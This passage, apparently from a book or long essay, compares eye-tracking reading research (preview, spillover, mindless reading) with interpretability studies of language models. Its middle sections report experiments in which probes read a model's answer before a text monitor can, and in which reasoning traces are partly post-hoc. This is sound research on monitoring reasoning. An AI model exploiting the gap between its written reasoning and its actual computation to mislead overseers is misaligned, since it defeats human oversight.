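Researchers can learn from a fixation because models such as these connect it to mental events and make testable predictions. A comparable model for attention weights would have to specify what information a position's vector contains at a given layer, since the token's name is not enough to determine this. It would also have to include the size of the value vector that each weight multiplies and the later components that use the result. It could then predict how much removing a particular weight would change the answer.

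The most important thing to specify for reasoning traces may be what makes a network move from one step to the next, or stop. In E-Z Reader, the eyes start to leave a word when recognition is near, before it is complete. A reasoning trace ends when the network produces the closing marker, and training on correct final answers gives no obvious reason for that marker to appear as soon as the answer is settled. A linking model would have to predict how long the text continues after the answer is settled, and how much computation for a step takes place before the network writes it.

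A useful model would also have to cover differences between tasks. Boppana and colleagues' probe could decode DeepSeek-R1's answer from the start on the question about the "New World Order", but on the Python question the answer changed as DeepSeek-R1 wrote its reasoning. Searching and reading also look alike but differ in how the visible behaviour relates to the processing. The comparison ends there, because nobody told DeepSeek-R1 to treat the two questions differently. The model should predict this relation from the question, before anyone runs a probe.

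The reading research suggests two ways to test such a model. Researchers could estimate its parameters from ordinary traces and then predict what happens when they edit a step, as Seelig and her co-authors did with the upcoming word. They could also compare it with a simple baseline like Kliegl's random reader. If longer traces seem to show more reasoning on harder problems, for example, trace length in the baseline should depend only on how many numbers and conditions the question contains. Hard questions often have more of both, and a language model may use more tokens just to restate them.

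## Preview: processing that runs ahead of the signal

When someone reads "The hikers saw a brown bear near the river" and looks at "brown", parafoveal preview lets them start processing "bear" before their eyes reach it. They could also predict from the earlier words that an animal will come next, as a person listening to the sentence could. Either preview or prediction can shorten the later fixation on "bear". To separate their effects, an experimenter has to change what the reader sees beside the fixated word while keeping the earlier words the same.

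### The boundary experiment

Keith Rayner published a way of doing this in 1975. A computer tracks the reader's eyes and places an invisible boundary just before the target word, here "bear":

1. While the reader looks at the words before the boundary, the screen shows a false preview, such as "txvu", where "bear" should be.
2. The eyes leave "brown" and jump towards the next word. As they cross the boundary, the computer replaces "txvu" with "bear".
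3. The change happens during the saccade, so most readers don't notice it.
4. The eye tracker records how long the reader looks at "bear".

In the comparison condition, "bear" is on the screen from the start. The preceding words are the same in both conditions, so "bear" is equally predictable. The extra time readers spend on "bear" after the false preview is the preview benefit.

*Do Readers Integrate Phonological Codes Across Saccades?* (Vasilev, Yates and Slattery, 2019) puts the usual preview benefit at about 25–45 milliseconds. That range comes from *Parafoveal preview effects from word N+1 and word N+2 during reading* (Vasilev and Angele, 2016), a meta-analysis of 93 boundary experiments. With a valid preview, first fixations averaged 247 milliseconds and gaze durations 284 milliseconds. Without one, they were about 26 and 40 milliseconds longer, increases of roughly 10% and 14%. Some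 of this increase may come from interference by the false letters rather than the loss of a helpful preview.

Readers only partly recognise a word during preview. To test whether they get the sound of "bear" in advance, researchers compare the preview "bare", which sounds the same, with "bean", which looks about as similar but sounds different. Across 27 experiments, Vasilev and colleagues found that a preview with the right sound shortened gaze durations by only about 4 milliseconds in alphabetic languages.

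Readers may also benefit slightly from previewing the second word ahead. In the 11 experiments that tested this, the benefit was about 5 milliseconds, with a 95% interval that included zero. Vasilev and Angele calculated an 87% probability that the effect on first fixations is larger than 1 millisecond. Both E-Z Reader and SWIFT can produce an effect of this size, so the effect doesn't show whether people read words one at a time or in parallel.

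The estimate did raise a puzzle for E-Z Reader. In one simulation, the model previewed the next word on 89% of trials, for 98 milliseconds. In a separate simulation, it previewed the second word ahead on 20% of trials, for 69 milliseconds. Dividing the measured benefits by these percentages gives the saving on the trials where preview occurred:

| | Next word | Second word ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit in first fixations | 25.9 ms | 5.4 ms |
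| Share of trials with preview | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Benefit on those trials | 29.1 ms | 27 ms |
| Simulated preview time | 98 ms | 69 ms |
| Benefit per millisecond of preview | 0.30 ms | 0.39 ms |

Preview would then be more efficient for the more distant word, although the reader sees it less clearly. But the data are far too imprecise to rule out a true benefit of 4.1 milliseconds for the second word instead of 5.4, which would make the two rates equal.

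Preview also affects how soon a fixation reflects the word the reader is looking at. Eyal Reingold and colleagues reported in 2012 that word frequency began to influence fixation durations 145 milliseconds into a fixation when readers had a valid preview, and much later when the preview was invalid. The eyes therefore respond quickly to a rare word partly because the reader processed letters from it during the previous fixation.

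### Foveal load and prediction

In 1990 John Henderson and Fernanda Ferreira proposed the foveal load hypothesis, that readers get less preview of the next word when the word they are fixating is hard. In their experiment, a rare word reduced the preview benefit for the word after it. E-Z Reader predicts this because a hard word leaves less time to preview the next one before the eyes move.

Two later experiments, with 48 students each, tested the idea on every word of a paragraph. The students read through a window that moved with their eyes. The window showed either the fixated word and the next word, or only the text up to the fixated word, with random letters hiding the text beyond it. When students could see the next word in advance, they read it faster if the word before it was common. Without this preview, the frequency of the earlier word made no difference. This is what the hypothesis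 predicts, since the extra time an easy word gives the reader can only be used for preview if the next word is visible.

Other studies have not supported the hypothesis, including two by Denis Drieghe and colleagues, in 2005 and 2017. Aaron Veldre and Sally Andrews suggested a reason in 2018. They found the effect only when the false preview was a string of letters that could not be an English word, so the effect may come from the difficulty of processing those letters rather than from too little preview time. The window experiments also used random letters, so they cannot rule this out.

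Those experiments also suggest that the effect of predictability may depend on preview. First fixations were shorter on predictable words only when students could see the words in advance, whereas word frequency had an effect with or without preview. Adrian Staub and Kirk Goddard, who found the same pattern, suggest that context helps readers interpret the blurred letters beside the point of fixation, and that readers no longer need this help once the word is in sharp central vision. The pattern is a problem for the E-Z Reader formula in the previous section, in which frequency and predictability shorten the same stage of processing.

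### Answers ahead of the trace

A language model has the whole question in its input before it writes the first word of a reasoning trace, so it could reach an answer from the question alone and write out the reasoning afterwards. It can't preview the later words of the trace, because they don't exist yet.

Boppana and colleagues measured how often the answer runs ahead of the text in this way. They compared probes, forced answering and a text monitor on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which more often take several steps. The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was told not to solve the questions itself and to withhold judgement until the text leaned towards an option.

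On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident in its answer throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

To put a number on the gap, the researchers compared how fast the methods improved:

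1. They divided each trace into 20 equal parts and calculated each method's average accuracy in each part.
2. They fitted a quadratic curve to the accuracies to smooth out noise.
3. They measured how steeply each curve rose in each part, and averaged the difference between the probe and the monitor, ignoring its sign.

In an invented example, accuracy rises linearly over the whole trace, from 85% to 95% for the probe and from 25% to 95% for the monitor. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.70, so the gap is 0.60. The researchers also calculated this measure with forced answering in place of the probe.

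| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the gap on the harder questions is only 0.012. Because the measure compares slopes, this means that the probe's and the monitor's accuracy improved at about the same rate. The gap would be zero even if the probe stayed 30 percentage points ahead throughout, so a small gap doesn't show that the monitor could get the answer from the text as soon as the probe could read it from the internal state. The probe was still somewhat ahead.

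The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap falls by only about half. The probes, which were trained only on MMLU-Redux, predicted GPT-OSS's final answer on GPQA-Diamond just 51% of the time, compared with 68% for DeepSeek-R1. But poor probes can't fully explain the weaker contrast, because forced answering doesn't use them and shows a similar pattern.

Model size also affected how early the probes became accurate. The researchers ran the MMLU-Redux questions on four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, probes started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. For the full model, with 671 billion parameters, they were accurate almost at once. This fits the idea that a model has less need to work out an answer in writing if it can recall it. But probes performed much alike on the models with 7, 14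 and 32 billion parameters, so they did not become accurate steadily earlier as model size increased.

The probe's early answers can also save tokens. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe is 95% confident and using the probe's answer saves 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and keeps 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saves half the tokens with the same relative accuracy. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% and 30% respectively, presumably at other thresholds.

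The text sometimes matched the internal state. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation about twice as often per step in traces where the probe was less confident. Such phrases are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty in a trace as a whole, but they don't reliably show when it occurred, because the researchers found no consistent order between the phrases and shifts in the probe's reading.

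### Whether the early answer is a guess

An early reading could come from the probe rather than the model, because a large enough probe might learn to solve some questions itself, using what the activations encode about the wording. Boppana and colleagues trained a second probe on random labels, and it predicted the model's answers no better than chance. This control does little to rule out the problem, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so even a probe capable of solving the questions would have failed. Forced answering is better evidence, since the model's own later layers produce the answer.

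The model's early answer could also be a first guess that the trace then tests. On the Python question described earlier, DeepSeek-R1's internal answer was wrong until the trace began discussing Python 3. A probe that predicts the final answer correctly in most cases shows that the model usually keeps its first guess, but it doesn't rule out that the trace could have changed it.

To test that, researchers have to change the trace. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did so with five small open models on four sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement about sport is plausible. They first trained probes on the last token before the trace. The probes predicted the eventual answer well on three of the sets, usually scoring above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. Scores were lower (0.69–0.88) on logical deduction, the set where writing out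 the reasoning helped the models most. As in the comparison of MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond, the answer was harder to predict when the model needed the trace.

The researchers then replaced the traces of correctly answered questions with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, no more than 20% of the answers changed, so the models could evidently answer most of these questions without the written reasoning. But when the researchers inserted a trace that argued for the wrong answer, the models changed more than half of their answers about anachronisms, the question set where traces helped accuracy least. An answer can therefore be available before the trace and still change, so the moment a probe can first read an answer is not necessarily the moment the model commits to it.

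### Whether the model uses the early answer

Information may also be present in a model's activations without affecting its output. A probe can detect this information but can't show whether the model uses it.

To test whether the models used the early answer, Cox and colleagues took the direction in activation space that separated "yes" from "no" answers before the trace and added it to the activations at every later token. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding a perpendicular vector of the same length. The comparison is necessary because any large disturbance can make a model answer at random, which reverses about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. In one case, the model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible. After the change, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible.

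This shows that the direction affects the final answer, but it is weaker evidence that an answer formed before the trace affects it. The researchers intervened even on the tokens where the model states its answer, so they may have pushed it towards "yes" or "no" at the last moment. Stopping the intervention before those tokens would separate the two explanations. They also had little success changing answers in the one reasoning model they tried, although probes could still read its answers in advance to some extent. DeepSeek-R1's early answers may be readable and also affect its final answers, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

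### Computing now for later tokens

Models also process ahead in ordinary text. Probes can partly predict a token several positions before the model writes it, which may look like planning. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two possible causes. In pre-caching, the model computes something to help with a later token, even though it is useless for the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the result happens to be useful later.

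Training can produce pre-caching because a prediction error affects more than the position where it occurs. Later positions draw on earlier ones through attention, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to reduce later errors:

training signal for the computation at position *i* = its effect on the error at *i* + its effects on the errors at all later positions

Myopic training removes the second term. A myopic model can still use earlier text, but it isn't trained to compute anything for later use. The difference in error between a myopic model and a normal one therefore measures how much pre-caching reduces error.

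They first built a task that rewards preparation. Each position receives a random number x, and some positions must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model would struggle to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at every position and add them up when a sum is required. Normally trained models learned to do this even when only 1% of positions required a sum, so that about 90% of the stored values were never used. Their error in that case was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

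On ordinary text, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 gained little from pre-caching. Its prediction error was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 when it could not use earlier positions. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text. The advantage of normal training grew with size in a series of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 result may not hold for much larger models.

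Newer work also suggests that predicting later tokens is weak evidence of planning. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that, in Google's Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than features that served the next token directly. How far ahead models encode information also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar encoded information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded much more about distant ones.

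### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word the model has already seen. A model could choose the rhyme when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it before starting the line and write towards it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Jacopin recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it ended the next line with "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

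The Anthropic researchers then suppressed those features and added one for "green". This changed the last word only when they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding features for a chosen word made the model end the line with it 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

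Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* why the intervention was necessary. They trained probes on open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to predict the second rhyme word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes at the first word of the new line. As a control, they tried to predict ordinary text eight tokens ahead, about the average distance to the rhyme, and did no better than guessing from token frequency.

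They then ran each model on a couplet with a different rhyme and copied its activation at the line break into the original run. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines took on the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, although copying the activation from the last word of the first line worked well. These two models encoded the rhyme at the line break but did not rely on it there, probably because the line break only holds a copy of information from the rhyme word, and later tokens attend to the rhyme word directly. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval of 48–78%, but the contrast between the models is clear.

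Smaller models may not plan at the line break. Jacopin tested open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no features for the coming rhyme there. Adding features for a new word at the line break made that word the first of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing the whole activation at every layer produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These results don't contradict the one for the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they limit how far we can generalise from it.

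A planned rhyme should also influence the words that lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls this backward planning, and calls it forward planning when an early representation changes the rhyme itself. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found forward planning in Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, where steering features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme. But when the researchers removed the last word written under steering and let the model finish without steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme had evidently done little to prepare for the new one. The figure is somewhat inflated because the test included only couplets that the model had originally rhymed correctly.

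### How preview changes the time premise

The time premise for reading is that people process a word only while looking at it. Preview makes this false, but the error is fairly small. It is about 40 milliseconds of gaze duration and rarely extends beyond the next word. Researchers can control for it by matching the words before the target, or measure it by blocking the preview.

For attention weights, the premise is that the model uses information at the layer where the weight occurs. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect at the line break to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which move information from the rhyme word to the line break. The model writes the rhyme about eight tokens later. The weights show when the information moves, but the model can store it and use it much later.

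Poor vision beyond the fovea limits how far ahead readers can process text, but reasoning traces have no such limit. The answer can be available before the first word of even a long trace. The point where a trace first states an answer is therefore only the latest point at which the model could have reached it. DeepSeek-R1's results on GPQA-Diamond suggest that the order of the text is a better guide to the order of the computation on problems the model can't solve without writing. GPT-OSS had a much larger gap on the same questions, so researchers need to check each model separately even on such problems.

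## Spillover: processing that continues after the signal has moved on

Preview lets readers start processing a word before their eyes reach it. Processing can also continue after their eyes have moved on, which is called spillover. If someone reading "The slow waltz captured her attention" is still processing "waltz" when their eyes reach "captured", some of the time they spend looking at "captured" goes to processing "waltz".

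Preview of "captured" shortens the later fixation on it, whereas spillover from "waltz" lengthens that fixation. Spillover also differs from rereading, because the eye tracker records the extra time on a later word, which may be easy to process. When readers go back to "waltz", the tracker records the extra time on "waltz", and the total time for that word includes it.

### A rare word and the word after it

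Rayner and Duffy (1986), in *Lexical complexity and fixation times in reading*, had 16 people read sentences that came in two versions, such as "The slow waltz captured her attention" and "The slow music captured her attention". The rare and common words had the same length, and the rest of the sentence was identical. These are the average gaze durations:

| | With the rare word | With the common word | Difference |
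|---|---|---|---|
| Word fixated before it | 263 ms | 258 ms | 5 ms |
| The rare or common word | 330 ms | 243 ms | 87 ms |
| Next word fixated | 296 ms | 259 ms | 37 ms |

The next word was the same in both versions, so its properties can't explain the 37 milliseconds. Someone who measured only the time on the rare word would miss about 30% of the extra reading time it caused. Remington (2018) describes spillover as a consistent finding but puts it at about 25% of the effect on the word itself, compared with 43% here. With eight pairs of words and 16 readers, the larger figure could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on the measure. The paper's abstract reports a longer first fixation after the rare word, but that difference was only 10 milliseconds and not statistically reliable.

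The delayed slowdown may sometimes be larger than the immediate one. In sentences such as "The teacher despised the unhappy child", gaze durations on negative verbs were only 9 milliseconds longer than on verbs like "rewarded", but gaze durations on the next word were 43 milliseconds longer. This difference was reliable across readers but not across sentences, so it may come from only a few sentences.

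A delayed slowdown isn't always spillover. In sentences like "He saw the boxer was barking at the cat", people spent 251 milliseconds on the ambiguous word, the same as on an unambiguous word such as "puppy". They slowed down only at the part that settled the meaning, where they took 82 milliseconds per character instead of 64. They had presumably taken "boxer" to mean an athlete and had to reinterpret it when they reached "barking". This is new processing triggered by a later word, so it isn't spillover in the strict sense, which is unfinished processing of an earlier word.

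Even the extra 37 milliseconds that readers spend after rare words have two possible explanations. Readers may still be fitting "waltz" into the sentence, which Rayner and Duffy thought likely, or they may have finished with "waltz" but had less time to preview "captured", as in the E-Z Reader model. The window experiments described earlier support the second explanation, though not conclusively, because the effect disappeared when readers had no preview.

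### Past, present and future words

*Tracking the Mind During Reading* (Kliegl, Nuthmann and Engbert, 2006) looked for spillover in ordinary reading. The study recorded the eye movements of 222 people, aged 16 to 84, as each read 144 German sentences. In 1982, Kliegl had criticised Just and Carpenter's regression for failing to separate correlated influences. The 2006 analysis estimated the effects of frequency, predictability and length for the previous, current and next word at once, along with the effects of where the eyes landed in the word and the length of the saccades before and after.

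The main analysis used 87,004 cases in which a reader fixated a word exactly once. The table shows how many milliseconds longer or shorter the fixation was when a word was ten times as frequent, or one unit more predictable on the researchers' scale. One unit is the difference between a word that 50% of people can guess from the preceding text and one that 88% can guess.

| | Ten times as frequent | One unit more predictable |
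|---|---|---|
| Previous word | −5.1 ms | −1.6 ms |
| Current word | −4.6 ms | −5.0 ms |
| Next word | −2.5 ms | +1.9 ms |

How long people looked at a word depended about as much on the frequency of the previous word as on the frequency of the word itself. This is hard to reconcile with the immediacy assumption. Kliegl and colleagues proposed an "eye-mind span" for silent reading, by analogy with reading aloud, where the eyes run ahead of the voice.

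In gaze durations, the effect of the previous word's frequency was less than a quarter as large as in single fixations, while the effect of the current word's frequency was almost three times as large. This may explain why Just and Carpenter, who used gaze durations, found almost no influence of the previous word. The two measures may differ because readers concentrate on a word when they fixate it more than once. They may also differ because readers are more likely to look twice at a hard word, so an analysis of single fixations leaves out many of the cases where the current word causes the most trouble.

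But Rayner and Duffy found spillover in gaze durations and not reliably in first fixations, which is almost the reverse. Their small experiment and the large regression both show an effect of the earlier word, but in different measures.

### Objections to the effects of upcoming words

The effects of the next word are more controversial, and E-Z Reader predicts none. In *Tracking the Mind During Reading Via Eye Movements*, Rayner, Pollatsek and colleagues (2007) questioned whether such effects are widespread and what correlational analyses can establish. They also questioned the restriction to words that readers fixated once.

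The eyes also don't always land where the reader intended. Radach and Kennedy, in *Eye movements in reading*, put the share of saccades that miss the intended word at 10–30%. If the eyes fall short, the reader may be attending to the next word while the tracker records a fixation on the current one. If they overshoot, time meant for one word is recorded on the next, which would look like spillover. Kliegl and colleagues recorded both eyes and got the same results when they kept only fixations with both eyes on the same word. This makes measurement error an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out saccades that missed the intended word.

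*Corrigendum to "Do successor effects in reading reflect lexical parafoveal processing?"* (Angele, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reported a more direct test with 128 readers. On some trials, a mask hid the next word until the eyes reached it. If people recognised the next word in advance, its properties should have stopped mattering when they couldn't see it. But they made shorter fixations before a predictable word whether or not the mask hid it, and the two conditions didn't differ reliably.

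The experiment shows that a regression analysis can find an effect of the next word when readers have no chance to read it. The effect may come from the preceding context, which is related to both words. It doesn't support the suggestion by Kliegl and colleagues that readers anticipate the next word without seeing it. They proposed this to explain why people looked longer at a word when the next one was predictable, but the effect in the masking experiment went in the opposite direction. The evidence for lasting effects of the previous word is much stronger, because experiments that change only one word also find them.

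### Longer pauses at the ends of clauses

Readers also tend to pause at the end of a clause or sentence. Keith Rayner, Gretchen Kambe and Susan Duffy found in 2000 that people looked longer at a word when it ended a clause. The usual explanation, known as wrap-up, is that readers use the pause to connect the parts of the clause and resolve anything still unclear. The next saccade was also longer, which suggests that readers had little unfinished processing to carry forward.

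In 2006, Masako Hirotani, Lyn Frazier and Rayner proposed that some of the pause comes from silent intonation, since readers may hesitate at a comma much as they would when reading aloud. Extra time on "waltz" in "After the band played the waltz, they left" is weak evidence that the word itself is difficult, because it may reflect work on the whole clause or a response to the comma.

### Including the earlier word in a regression

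To separate the cost of a word from the cost of the one before it, an analyst can include both in the same regression:

time on word *n* = a + b × (difficulty of word *n*) + c × (difficulty of word *n* − 1)

This example uses ten words and invented numbers. Difficulty is 0 for an easy word and 1 for a hard one. An easy word after another easy word takes 200 milliseconds to read. A hard word adds 40 milliseconds to its own reading time and 20 to the next word's. Hard words usually appear next to each other, as they might in a technical phrase.

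| Previous word | Current word | Number of cases | Time on current word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 4 | 200 ms |
| Hard | Easy | 1 | 220 ms |
| Easy | Hard | 1 | 240 ms |
| Hard | Hard | 4 | 260 ms |

An analyst who ignores the previous word will find that the five hard words average (240 + 4 × 260) / 5 = 256 milliseconds and the five easy ones average (4 × 200 + 220) / 5 = 204. The difference is 52 milliseconds, although a hard word adds only 40 to its own reading time. The other 12 come from the previous word, which was hard for 80% of the hard words and 20% of the easy ones. A hard previous word adds 20 milliseconds, and 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 12. The analyst would find this 12-millisecond effect even if a word's difficulty had no effect on its own reading time.

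The error can also go the other way. Hard nouns often follow easy words such as "the". If four of the five hard words followed an easy word, and four of the five easy words followed a hard one, the same comparison would give 28 milliseconds instead of 40.

The full regression avoids both errors because it compares words whose predecessors are equally difficult. Here the difference is 240 − 200 or 260 − 220, which is 40 milliseconds either way. The regression also estimates the spillover at 20 milliseconds, so a hard word adds 60 milliseconds in total. It doesn't explain why the spillover occurs, since unfinished processing and lost preview would both make c positive.

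### How a token's position comes to hold other tokens

A transformer has no unfinished work to carry over in this sense, because each layer finishes its computation at a position before the next layer uses the result. It does carry over information, so a later head that attends to "key" in "The key turned" may be retrieving information about "The".

Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes the whole network as repeated mixing of this kind. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so each head mixes in at least a little from every position it can attend to. With enough mixing, the vectors at different positions would become nearly identical. The residual stream slows this because every position keeps its own vector and adds to it.

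Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), is a way of tracing the mixture back to the original tokens:

1. Average the attention weights of all the heads in a layer.
2. Halve these weights and add 0.5 to each position's weight on itself. This stands for the vector that the residual stream carries forward.
3. Multiply the resulting shares along every path from an original token to the final position, and add up the paths.

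In another example with invented weights, the first layer gives "key" 0.8 from "The" and 0.2 from itself. It gives "turned" 0.2 from "The", 0.2 from "key" and 0.6 from itself. In the second layer, "turned" takes 0.8 from "key", 0.2 from itself and almost nothing from "The". After step 2, the shares are:

| Position being updated | From "The" | From "key" | From "turned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key", layer 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
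| "turned", layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "turned", layer 2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "turned", rollout over both layers | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The share of "The" in the mixture is 0.4 × 0.4 through "key" plus 0.6 × 0.1 through "turned", or 0.22. A heat map of the second layer would still show no attention to "The".

Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better with the effect of removing each token than raw weights did. But, like the weights, rollout leaves out the length of the value vectors, as well as the feedforward blocks, which can transform or remove information. It can only add shares together, whereas real vectors can cancel out. Averaging the heads also hides cases in which one head does all the relevant copying.

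Attention sinks make the problem worse in models that generate text. If every later position puts half its attention weight on the first token, rollout moves a quarter of each position's remaining attribution to that token in every layer. After ten layers, the first token has at least 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, of the attribution, even if its value vectors are so short that it contributes almost nothing.

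A better measure of influence is how much a slight change to the vector at one position changes the vector at a later one. Lee calls this the most faithful measure of lost information in graph neural networks, which mix information along the links of a network, but notes that the mathematical bounds based on it are impractical at scale. The measure also applies only to small changes, not to large ones such as replacing one word with another.

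### Clause content at punctuation marks

Mixing can make a token important even if it has little meaning of its own. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Curt Tigges and colleagues found a direction in activation space that encoded sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. The models represented sentiment at words such as "wonderful", but also at commas, full stops and names that came later. When the researchers removed the direction at every position, one model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews fell by 76%. It fell by 36% when they removed the direction only at commas, so the model evidently used the information stored there.

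Later work suggests that this isn't limited to sentiment. In *LLM-Microscope* (2025), Anton Razzhigaev and colleagues tried to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token, and found that punctuation and articles held a surprising amount of it. Deleting such tokens from the input also lowered accuracy on question-answering tests, though this is weaker evidence because the remaining text is ungrammatical. In *SepLLM* (2024), Guoxuan Chen and colleagues let models attend only to the first few tokens, punctuation marks and the most recent text. Llama-3-8B kept about the same accuracy on grade-school mathematics with more than half of its stored keys and values discarded, so it probably didn't need the individual words of earlier clauses.

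A head that puts heavy weight on a comma may be retrieving the content of a clause, or the comma may be an attention sink. The size of the value vector and the effect of removing it can help distinguish these cases. Experiments that redirect attention to function words are also harder to interpret, because those positions may already hold content from their neighbours.

Like the pauses of human readers, these commas suggest that the end of a clause is a good place to look for information about the whole clause. The comparison applies only to where the information is, because a transformer uses no more layers on a comma than on any other token. Stored information may also have no effect on the output, as with the rhymes that two of Ma and Rui's models encoded at the line break.

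### Backtracking and "aha" moments in traces

In a reasoning trace, a sentence such as "Wait, that's wrong" seems to mark where the model changes its mind. To test this, Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations, which they call "inflection points", and compared these with their probe's readings.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote such phrases about twice as often in traces where the probe was less confident. On MMLU-Redux, there were 2.0 inflection points per 100 steps in the traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. The paper's abstract says inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which is stronger than these numbers support. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 3.8 per 100 steps, which implies that roughly 15% of its inflection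 points were in the confident traces.

The comparison also doesn't isolate shifts in the model's internal answer. A trace in which the probe stayed at 70% throughout would count among the less confident ones, even though that answer never changed.

The researchers looked for a closer connection by checking what happened within ten steps of a shift, which they defined as a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. With DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. This could be a kind of spillover, in which the internal answer changes first and the text reflects the change later. But the pattern didn't hold on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. With GPT-OSS, inflection points also tended to come before shifts, which might mean that writing the phrase helped cause the change. The results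 varied considerably with the length of the window and the size of the shift.

A window of ten steps is imprecise, like checking only whether a reader made a long fixation somewhere in the ten words after a rare one. The regression model from reading research would be more precise. For each step, a researcher could predict the change in the probe's reading from the phrases in that step, in each of the previous few steps and in each of the next few. This would separate the effects of neighbouring steps, which matters because a model that writes "wait" once may well write it again soon afterwards. It still wouldn't show whether a phrase caused the change or resulted from it. To test that, the researcher would have to delete or replace the phrase and let the model continue.

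The probe's reading can also lag behind the model's computation, because the probe pools information from all the tokens so far. Its reading at step 40 depends partly on the previous 39 steps, and new evidence may have to outweigh older evidence before the reading changes. Even if the reading shifts at exactly the step containing "Wait", the computation that changed the answer could have happened several sentences earlier.

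## Signals without the processing they suggest

With preview and spillover, readers still process a word, but before or after they look at it. In mindless reading, their eyes keep moving along the lines while they think about something else, and they take in little of the text. Attention weights and reasoning traces may likewise occur without the processing they suggest.

### Mindless reading

In an experiment published in 2010, four students at the University of Pittsburgh read all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* over 12 to 15 sessions of about an hour each, while a camera tracked their eyes. They pressed a key whenever they noticed that their minds had wandered, and every two to four minutes they answered a prompt about whether their minds were wandering at that moment. On average, they reported mind-wandering at 9.3% of these prompts. They still got 81% of the four-option comprehension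 questions right, so they were following the novel most of the time.

The researchers compared eye movements over windows of 2.5 seconds to two minutes before each report. In the longer windows, students' fixations were longer before they caught themselves wandering than during normal reading. The difference was less consistent when they reported wandering in response to a prompt. The researchers also concluded that word length and frequency affected fixation times less during mindless reading.

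The evidence for this second conclusion is mixed. Students were reading normally at about 550 prompts and wandering at only 53, and they caught themselves wandering another 90 times. With so little data on mindless reading, an effect could easily miss statistical significance without being any smaller. In the ten seconds before prompts at which students were wandering, the estimated effect of word frequency on gaze duration was larger than in normal reading (3.95 versus 2.92 milliseconds per step on a logarithmic scale). The clearest loss came in the ten seconds before students caught themselves, when neither word length nor frequency had a detectable effect on gaze duration.

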